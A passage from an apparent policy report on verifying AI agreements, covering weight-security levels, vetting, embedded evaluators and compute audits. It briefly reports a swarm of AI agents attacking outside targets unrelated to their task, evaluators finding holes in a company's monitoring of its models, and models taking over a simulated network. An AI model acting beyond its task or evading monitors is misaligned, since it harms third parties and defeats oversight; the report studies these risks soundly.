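Sharing evidence can also expose how it was obtained. A copied document can reveal who had access to it, and an intercepted call can reveal which phones an agency is listening to. Agencies therefore often forbid partners to pass on shared intelligence without permission. If an agency publishes only its conclusion, the accused state can say it was made up. Other governments have reason to take that denial seriously after the case of Curveball, the informant whose false claims about Iraqi biological weapons were used to justify the 2003 invasion.

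A trusted agency can check some of this evidence in private. The IAEA has used intelligence from member states in its work on Iran and North Korea, and it often learns of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. It can also expose false intelligence, as it did in March 2003 when it told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, because an international agency with its own spies would create new risks for every member.

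The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let states request an inspection of a suspected site based on credible intelligence. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, even if the other had strong evidence.

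## Verifying the protection of model weights and vetting the people with access

A challenge inspection might uncover a hidden training project, but a group that steals a finished model doesn't need to train one. It could remove the model's refusals with a little extra training and run it without the developer's filters, so the weapons rule would also have to cover how developers guard their weights. Good security would also make other checks easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, which the Verifier could then watch closely.

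The most capable thieves of model weights work for governments. If an American agency inspected a Chinese laboratory's security, the laboratory would have to prove that it could keep out American spies, and the inspection would give the agency a chance to spy.

### Five levels of security

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based on published work and interviews with 32 experts. The scale defines each level by the attackers it should stop.

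| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practice |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; approval by several people; software for using the weights that makes copying harder |
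| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

An inspector can check the measures in the last column, but the rule is about stopping the attackers in the middle column. Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A Verifier could therefore confirm every measure on the SL5 list and still not know whether those measures would keep a state out.

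It is also unclear how well companies protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security in 11 companies' published policies, but a policy only states what a company promises to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025 that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. However, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported on 5 December that security assessments had placed both companies below SL3. Assessments of named companies are stronger evidence than a general estimate, but a foreign government would want to know who made them and what they tested.

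*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, wants companies to have the option of SL5 sooner, by 2028 or 2029.

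The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take longest to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The design is meant mainly for models that a company uses internally, for instance to automate its own research. A model that answers the public has to be reachable from outside, and RAND concluded that protecting such a model at SL5 would require developing new hardware. For now, an agreement about public models could realistically require SL3, and perhaps SL4 later.

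### What an outsider could check

Baker and colleagues mostly leave cybersecurity out of their framework, but they point to two sources of evidence about it. Staff can report whether the company follows security practices that plainly affect their daily work. On-chip features and network taps can check compliance with rules inside a cluster, and might show that a model stays contained, with every copy encrypted so that only other chips with the same protections can read it.

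Staff may know about security problems before an incident occurs. A recording device was discovered in an OpenAI executive conference room in October. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. An inspector who interviewed those employees could have heard their concerns years before the device was found.

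Inspectors could start with simple methods. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification suggests that they could almost immediately begin visiting data centres to audit security and install cameras. The table gives possible checks for five main controls.

| Control | Possible check | What the check could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Compare the list of authorised staff with the computer system's permissions; ask randomly chosen staff what they can open | The names of people worth bribing or blackmailing |
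| Two-person approval | Have one employee attempt a protected action alone; sample the access log | Who approves access, and which actions matter most |
| Limit on outgoing data | Try to send a dummy file faster than the limit allows | How slowly a thief would have to work |
| Isolated network | Trace the cables; search for radio signals | The layout of the network and the building |
| Staff screening | Ask staff when and how the company screened them | The company's criteria, which a spy could prepare for |

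Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to model weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Inspectors could use interviews to test whether a company keeps to the number set in an agreement. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees declares that 30 have access when 200 actually do. If inspectors interview 50 of the other 1,970 employees at random, they have about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 170 undeclared people. This assumes that staff answer honestly and know what they can open. An administrator may have permissions that nobody remembers granting, so inspectors would also need to test the system itself.

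Two-person approval is easier to demonstrate. The draft SL5 standard suggests splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone. An inspector could watch one of them try and fail, without seeing the weights or the key. This test wouldn't rule out an emergency override, which an attacker could also use. Inspectors could look for signs of one by sampling the log for entries without a second approval. If 2% of entries lacked a second approval, a random sample of 150 would include at least one about 95% of the time, provided the log is complete.

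A limit on outgoing data works because weights are large:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

At a limit of one megabit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, and at a tenth of that rate it would take two and a half years. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to a quarter, so the limit mainly gives guards longer to notice a theft. RAND's experts argued about this control more heatedly than about most others. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use. The SL5 draft also lets staff move larger amounts on encrypted drives, so an inspector who tested only the cable would miss that route.

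None of these limits would protect a company's research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for them, because someone can pass on some insights in a brief conversation or learn them by glimpsing a screen.

The best security, including an isolated network, would block some of the verification methods described earlier. The SL5 draft calls for shielded rooms, no wireless devices, and power equipment that prevents information from leaking through the power lines. A Verifier's sensor for electric current would therefore have to sit inside the shielding, and a network tap would have no outside link for sending its hashes. Inspectors could collect the data in person, but guards would then have to control their visits too.

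### A map of the defences is itself a secret

RAND's measures for SL4 include treating details of the security system as sensitive. RAND also advises companies to defend against every kind of attack, warning that strength in one defence doesn't make up for weakness in another. A thief who read a report that rated a company's guards highly and its software poorly would know to attack the software.

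A single verdict, such as "meets SL3", reveals much less. But "meets SL3" still suggests that the company may not be able to stop a state, and a failing verdict reveals a gap somewhere. The two sides could agree to delay the verdict until the company has fixed the gap, but inspectors from the rival state would know about it in the meantime.

Tests can check a company's defences without a full map of them. The company could place a dummy file among its real weights and let hired attackers try to steal it. A successful theft would prove that the defences have a hole, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that they are secure. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). *AI Security Priorities* ranks standards for such tests second among all its priorities for cost-effectiveness. Several of its authors work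 for Irregular, which sells these tests, though RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

The attackers' skill also limits how much a test can show. A team of professionals can imitate a criminal gang, so it could test SL3 fairly well. Testing SL5 would require the methods of an agency such as the US National Security Agency, which would not reveal them to a Chinese laboratory, and the laboratory would not let the agency in. Each government could test its own companies, but its rival would have to trust it to report the results truthfully.

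A trusted third party could hold the details and report only the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies, in which outside auditors verify security claims using deep, secure access to private information. If the parties were rival states, an auditor with details of both sides' defences would become a prime target for spies. The auditor could reduce this danger by giving each inspector only one security control or building to examine and by keeping the full records at the site.

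*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that companies report staff violations of security rules as part of their evidence. Records of past incidents are hard to interpret, however, because a company that searches harder finds more of them. For example, RAND's SL3 measures include regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, so a discovered microphone could mean that security failed, that a sweep worked, or both. A Verifier who punished companies for reporting incidents would also give them a reason to stop looking.

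### Vetting staff

Ordinary background checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. Investigations for a government security clearance also cover debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media activity. Gekker and colleagues want to adapt the clearance process for AI companies, either by extending clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or by using parts of the process without granting a clearance. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who got American technology jobs using stolen identities.

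AI companies have begun to guard against spying by states. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting people with intelligence backgrounds. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access after a bugging device was found at OpenAI.

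The SL5 draft would put every job in one of five tiers. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses. In the top two tiers, the company would also interview the employees and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Staff in the third tier would have to report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth would have to report their travel. Only people in the top tier could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two would always have to be present. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company's vetting may not be enough against a state.

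Employers can continue reviewing people after hiring them, to catch changes in their circumstances or behavior. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes how the US government continuously vets people with clearances and monitors activity on its classified networks. It recommends adapting these measures to AI models with similar access. Monitoring would probably transfer to models better than background checks, which look for risk factors such as debts and foreign relatives that models don't have. Scher suggests letting international inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, with automated analysis to protect privacy.

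The longest record of continuing review comes from nuclear weapons. Under the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors, doctors and colleagues report signs of trouble such as heavy drinking, and a commander can quickly remove someone from nuclear duties. The physician Herbert Abrams found that the programme removed roughly 3% to 5% of its members each year between 1975 and 1990. These figures show that initial screening misses many problems or that problems develop later, but not how many of the people removed would have done harm or how many dangerous people stayed.

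The programme also depends on people reporting their colleagues. In 2014, the US Air Force discovered that dozens of nuclear missile officers, all in jobs that required certification as reliable, had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it.

In 2009, an American advisory board on biosecurity considered a national reliability programme for scientists who work with dangerous pathogens. The FBI had recently concluded that an Army scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The board still advised against a programme because it found too little evidence that such measures reduce the insider threat to justify the burden on research. Its finding suggests that having a vetting programme does not prove that an organisation is secure.

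Vetting is a burden partly because it rejects honest people. Suppose 2,000 people apply for sensitive jobs and four are foreign agents. If vetting rejects 75% of the agents and 5% of the others, it stops three agents, lets one through, and turns away about 100 honest applicants. These rates are invented, and 75% may be too high, since *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that even world-class vetting struggles to catch foreign agents. A company can limit the damage by reserving its strictest vetting for the few people who control the weights, and by letting everyone else use the model through software that makes copying difficult.

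Vetting may also reject some groups more often than others. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Excluding them all would be unjust, and American companies would lose many of their best people. Milder suspicion can also drive people away. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Companies could instead judge applicants on specific ties, such as undisclosed payments from a foreign government, and let them appeal. This would be fairer, but a person with parents in a rival state may still face pressure from that state through no fault of their own.

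A clean record also doesn't guarantee future loyalty. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he began spying for Moscow, and he passed two polygraph tests while doing so. Two-person approval is the best safeguard against this because it doesn't depend on any one person staying trustworthy. If each employee has a 1% chance of working for a foreign state, the chance that both members of a random pair do is about one in 10,000. The chance is higher if a spy can recruit a colleague or choose a partner, so companies should rotate the pairs.

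Vetting can also undermine other parts of verification. A state that selects staff for loyalty may end up with people who won't steal the weights but won't report a treaty violation either. Rules that require staff to report foreign contacts could expose an employee who spoke to international inspectors. An agreement would have to exempt those conversations and bar the Prover from counting them against anyone.

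A Verifier would find it hard to judge the quality of vetting. It could ask staff whether the company had interviewed their references, but it could not expect to read their background-check files, which list the debts, illnesses and family ties that a spy would exploit. In 2015, the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen such records on 21.5 million people, and American officials suspected China. A common vetting standard might also require changes to privacy and employment laws. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states repeatedly objected to IAEA proposals that would have required them to change national laws.

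### Vetting inspectors

The Prover has just as much reason to worry about the people the Verifier sends. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, both the state that requests a challenge inspection and the state that receives it must approve the inspectors. A central technical body keeps lists of approved people, because the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours and would not have time to vet new inspectors. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

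The right to reject inspectors has precedents, and states have used it to weaken inspections. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state must consent to each inspector and can withdraw its consent later. In September 2023, Iran barred several experienced inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group there. The agency's board can consider repeated refusals that impede inspections, but it cannot force a state to admit an inspector.

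The draft treaty does not say what grounds would justify a refusal, so a state could reject the people most likely to find something. One solution would be to give each side a fixed number of refusals and then choose the team at random. Suppose the Verifier lists 100 people, 30 of them hardware specialists, and the Prover may strike out 20. If it strikes out 20 specialists, a team of eight drawn from the rest has about a one in three chance of including no specialist. Separate lists and limits for each skill would prevent this, but only if there are enough experts. Experts in chip security are so scarce that the Prover might be able to reject most of those willing to serve.

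Once inside, inspectors would have escorts. The SL5 draft already requires escorts for anyone without the highest clearance, and requires the company to log everything such visitors do. Escorts can keep an inspector from leaving the agreed route, but they also see what interests the inspector and can warn their colleagues. Choosing rooms and records at random, at the last moment, would make those warnings less useful.

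Each side has reason to distrust the measuring equipment, since the Verifier could hide a recorder in a device and the Prover could rig one to give false readings. If the Verifier brings ten identical devices and the Prover picks nine to take apart, a single altered device has a 10% chance of escaping examination. The inspectors then use the tenth while both sides watch it constantly.

Permanent inspectors would notice more than visiting ones because they would learn what normal work looks like and could spot a change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar full-time auditors for high-risk AI organisations. These auditors would also overhear conversations and see screens for years, which could expose secrets. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites, such as military data centres,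 rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. This would protect secrets, but it would also mean fewer visits by foreign inspectors to the places where a government could most easily hide a violation.

Inspectors will remember what they saw even if they are searched as they leave. An agreement could bar them from working for an AI developer for some years afterwards, much as the SL5 draft restricts the later jobs of people who control weights. A ban that is too long would discourage the best experts from becoming inspectors. A short one might be enough to protect research methods that soon go out of date, but not the layout of a building. A ban could stop an inspector from taking secrets to a rival company, but it could not stop a government from questioning its own citizens when they came home. The Prover's main protection against that risk is to limit what inspectors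 see.

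## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

A few AI companies now let outsiders see far more than a rival state's inspector could expect to see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the company Hugging Face.

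The plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside teams with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The later steps need agreement between companies and then between governments, but Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026).

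### What the companies did next

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

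A second team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

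The outside work on OpenAI published since the pledge has consisted of short projects. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Altman promised ongoing access, which would also let evaluators see what happens between such projects.

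The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. Publishing these conditions lets readers judge how far the result applies to a real attack. Like SecureBio's report, however, the test covers only declared models (subgoal 1B). To rely on the results, a rival of Britain or the United States would also have to trust a British agency.

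### Who controls the published report

METR has worked under at least three sets of terms in 2026. The first set covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Except where the report noted otherwise, nothing they removed was important to METR's conclusions.

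The second project produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. This time, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say so and describe in general terms what was missing.

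The embedded team faces fewer restrictions on what it can publish. Syzov reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
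|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models and their chains of thought; other non-public evidence | Approved which of its non-public evidence appeared |
| Assessment of research speed, August to October | Test scores of unreleased models, training records and staff interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Could redact anything non-public |
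| Embedded team, from October | Internal tools, offices and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Can redact only in categories set beforehand |

As with managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the right to describe a redaction at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, which in this case is a great deal.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. An outsider can check little of the reasoning that led from these scores to METR's overall judgment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on its judgment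 "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason for withholding the details was that they could help other developers go faster.

METR could nevertheless give the public a clearer idea than Anthropic's own report had of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed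 the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been more critical in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said the report's own evidence did not establish that the risk was very low, and accepted that conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since.

These disagreements are good evidence that an evaluator can criticise the company it evaluates and keep its access, since Anthropic let in METR's embedded team five months after the May review. They are weaker evidence that METR would catch deliberate deception. In the assessment of research speed, Anthropic supplied the records and could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

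Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to its models by codenames. In two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

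### Accounting for computing by purpose

Even an evaluator who works inside an AI company may not know how much of the company's computing goes into making its next model more capable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report this and let auditors check the figures. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to slow down as soon as possible.

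Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI, except switching off the chips, needs such a check. For instance, if a company promises to delay its staff's use of a new model, an auditor has to confirm that none of the company's computers is running it. A rule that only delayed large training runs would let companies keep finding better algorithms. They could then advance suddenly when training resumed, or a rival could steal the unused discoveries.

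Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the details. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on 1,000 chips for 12 hours:

1. The company logs 12,000 chip-hours, with the type of chip, the time, the person responsible, and the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the job by purpose. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest. Anything that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company then estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
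3. The company adds up the hours and publishes the share spent on each purpose, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure against the company's records.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers in ways that later feed into training. Safeguards against misuse and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. In their example of a company that is slowing down, the share for capabilities research falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

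The public would see these totals, the method behind them, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also see short descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company had classed as *not* improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing in that class were really capabilities work, the sample would include some of it about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though someone would still have to recognise it from the description. Only the company and its auditor would see the code, data and conversations.

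### What the 6% estimate assumes

Dean and Larsen think this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They worry most that companies would do research on computers outside the audit or label capabilities work as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, since a team can stretch a definition a little at a time. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure.

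That figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks, not from a test in which someone tried to cheat. How much the error matters also depends on the limit. If the error is 6% of *all* the company's computing, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is nearly a third more. Under a cap of 10%, which Lifland uses as an example, the true figure could be 16%, or 60% more than allowed.

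The estimate depends on auditors finding all of the company's computers. Lifland distinguishes this from the easier task of checking the computers they can see. A company could rent machines through a partner, or use another developer's public model to do its research. Auditors inside one company would have trouble seeing either, although they might find the payments.

Auditors also have to agree on what counts as capabilities work, and Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition. Counting mixed projects as capabilities work closes an obvious loophole, but then some safety research uses up the allowance. Another difficulty is that some private customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations, so the log would show how much text the model processed but not the text itself. A company could disguise its own research as such a customer's work. Auditors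 could look for accounts with unusual traffic, but couldn't read the conversations afterwards.

Finally, limiting the share of computing used for capabilities does not limit the amount. In Dean and Larsen's examples, slowing down cuts that share from 66% (counting the customer work that feeds into training) to 20%. If the company's total computing then grew 3.3-fold, it would do as much capabilities research as before while still reporting 20%. To prevent this, a rule would also have to limit chip-hours, and the published figures would have to include the total, which a company might want to keep secret.

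So I would not count on an error as small as 6% against a determined company, but a much less accurate audit could still be useful for a first rule. An audit accurate to within 15 percentage points could distinguish a company that spends 66% on capabilities research from one that spends 20%, though it couldn't enforce a cap of 10%.

### How hard did the auditor look?

Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

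METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed went deeper than a test of one model, but it was far from the highest level because it ended after eleven weeks and depended on records that Anthropic chose to provide. An embedded team should get closer, because it can notice things that nobody thought to show it. To reach that level, the team would need evidence that the company can't alter, such as records from a network tap or a sample of work rerun in a verification cluster.

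The levels would also make it harder for a company to mislead people about how thoroughly it was audited. It could no longer use the same word, "audited", for both a two-week test and a year of unrestricted access. But a high level only means that the audit was thorough, and a thorough audit can still find that a company's safety is poor.

### Pay, licences and liability

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, which is hard to reconcile with a contract of this size.

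METR relies on donations rather than fees, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. This makes it more independent than a paid consultant, but not completely independent, because AI companies can still withdraw its access.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evaluators would also need more than independence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as about evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

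In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

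The bill looked modest compared with Amodei's public position. In June, The Decoder reported, Amodei had called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles for a future law.

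The case for licensing evaluators is that a company can otherwise hire whichever one is easiest to please. A licensing body could exclude incompetent evaluators and punish those who overlook faults. But regulators have no agreed standard for judging applicants, and strict rules could shut out small nonprofits in a field that already has too few experts. A government could also refuse licences to its critics.

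Licensing alone would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when AI companies pay their own evaluators. Arthur Andersen was a licensed accounting firm when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and in 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. A shared fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to companies would address the conflict more directly, because an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the company it examined.

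Liability could give both sides a reason to be careful. Dean and Larsen propose putting the computing disclosures first in the safety framework that California law requires from frontier developers, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real penalties. Executives could still lie, or staff could mislead their leaders, but a chief executive who might be punished for a false figure would probably have it checked first.

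It is harder to decide what evaluators should be liable for. It seems more reasonable to hold them liable for negligence or for hiding a fault they found than for every disaster they failed to predict. If they had to pay for those disasters, few nonprofits could afford the work, and the remaining evaluators would write vague reports to avoid being wrong. Each AI company would remain responsible for its own models, as Anthropic says it will.

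### From a willing company to an unwilling state

All of this evidence comes from companies that agreed to be examined, and such companies are probably not typical. A company with something to hide could refuse, or let evaluators in and steer them towards its best-run projects. In a democracy, its employees could still talk to journalists or sue. A state that wanted to hide a project could control the records and the courts, threaten the staff, and expel the evaluators when they came close to finding it.

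A state would also have more to protect. Anthropic chose METR itself and gave it unusual access, yet still kept most of the best evidence out of the published assessment. A Chinese laboratory would have far less reason to trust an American team with a company laptop, as would an American laboratory with a Chinese team. A treaty could copy METR's right to say publicly what it was not allowed to show, but not the goodwill that led Anthropic to let METR see the evidence.

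## Which AI agreements could be verified today

Two rival governments would probably show each other less than Anthropic showed METR, so they would need agreements they can verify with less access. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and rate how well states could verify each one today and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
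|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect an emergency from what computers are doing, and respond | No | Maybe |
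| Regulate | Set rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggested an agreement of the first type. The United States and China would share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. The receiving state could try out a test for itself, but the sender couldn't tell whether the receiver was using it to prevent a dangerous capability or to develop one, a problem that chips also raise.

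States that pool resources can watch how their joint institution uses them. Harack and colleagues give the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with industries central to its members' security. A joint AI laboratory would have the same advantage, but members could not use it to see what the others were doing at home. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of topics for further research, describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. One international project would develop frontier models, and rules would keep every other project well behind it. Verifying those rules would be as hard as verifying any other rules for data centres.

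An agreement to warn the other side about serious AI incidents needs little more than a staffed phone line. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, and consultations after each incident. But if no warnings came, neither side could be sure that the other had nothing to report. The "No" in the table applies to a more ambitious agreement, under which states would detect emergencies by monitoring the computing itself.

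These ratings are expert judgments. Harack and colleagues assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. An agreement that exempted such work would be easier to verify, but a state could then hide a violation by calling it military.

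### What inspectors could check now

Scher and Thiergart rate three narrower goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a test of a model is authentic.

Finding chips is the easiest verification task. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Checking the chips' locations remotely would require new chips or an added security processor. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a data centre can be spread across many buildings.

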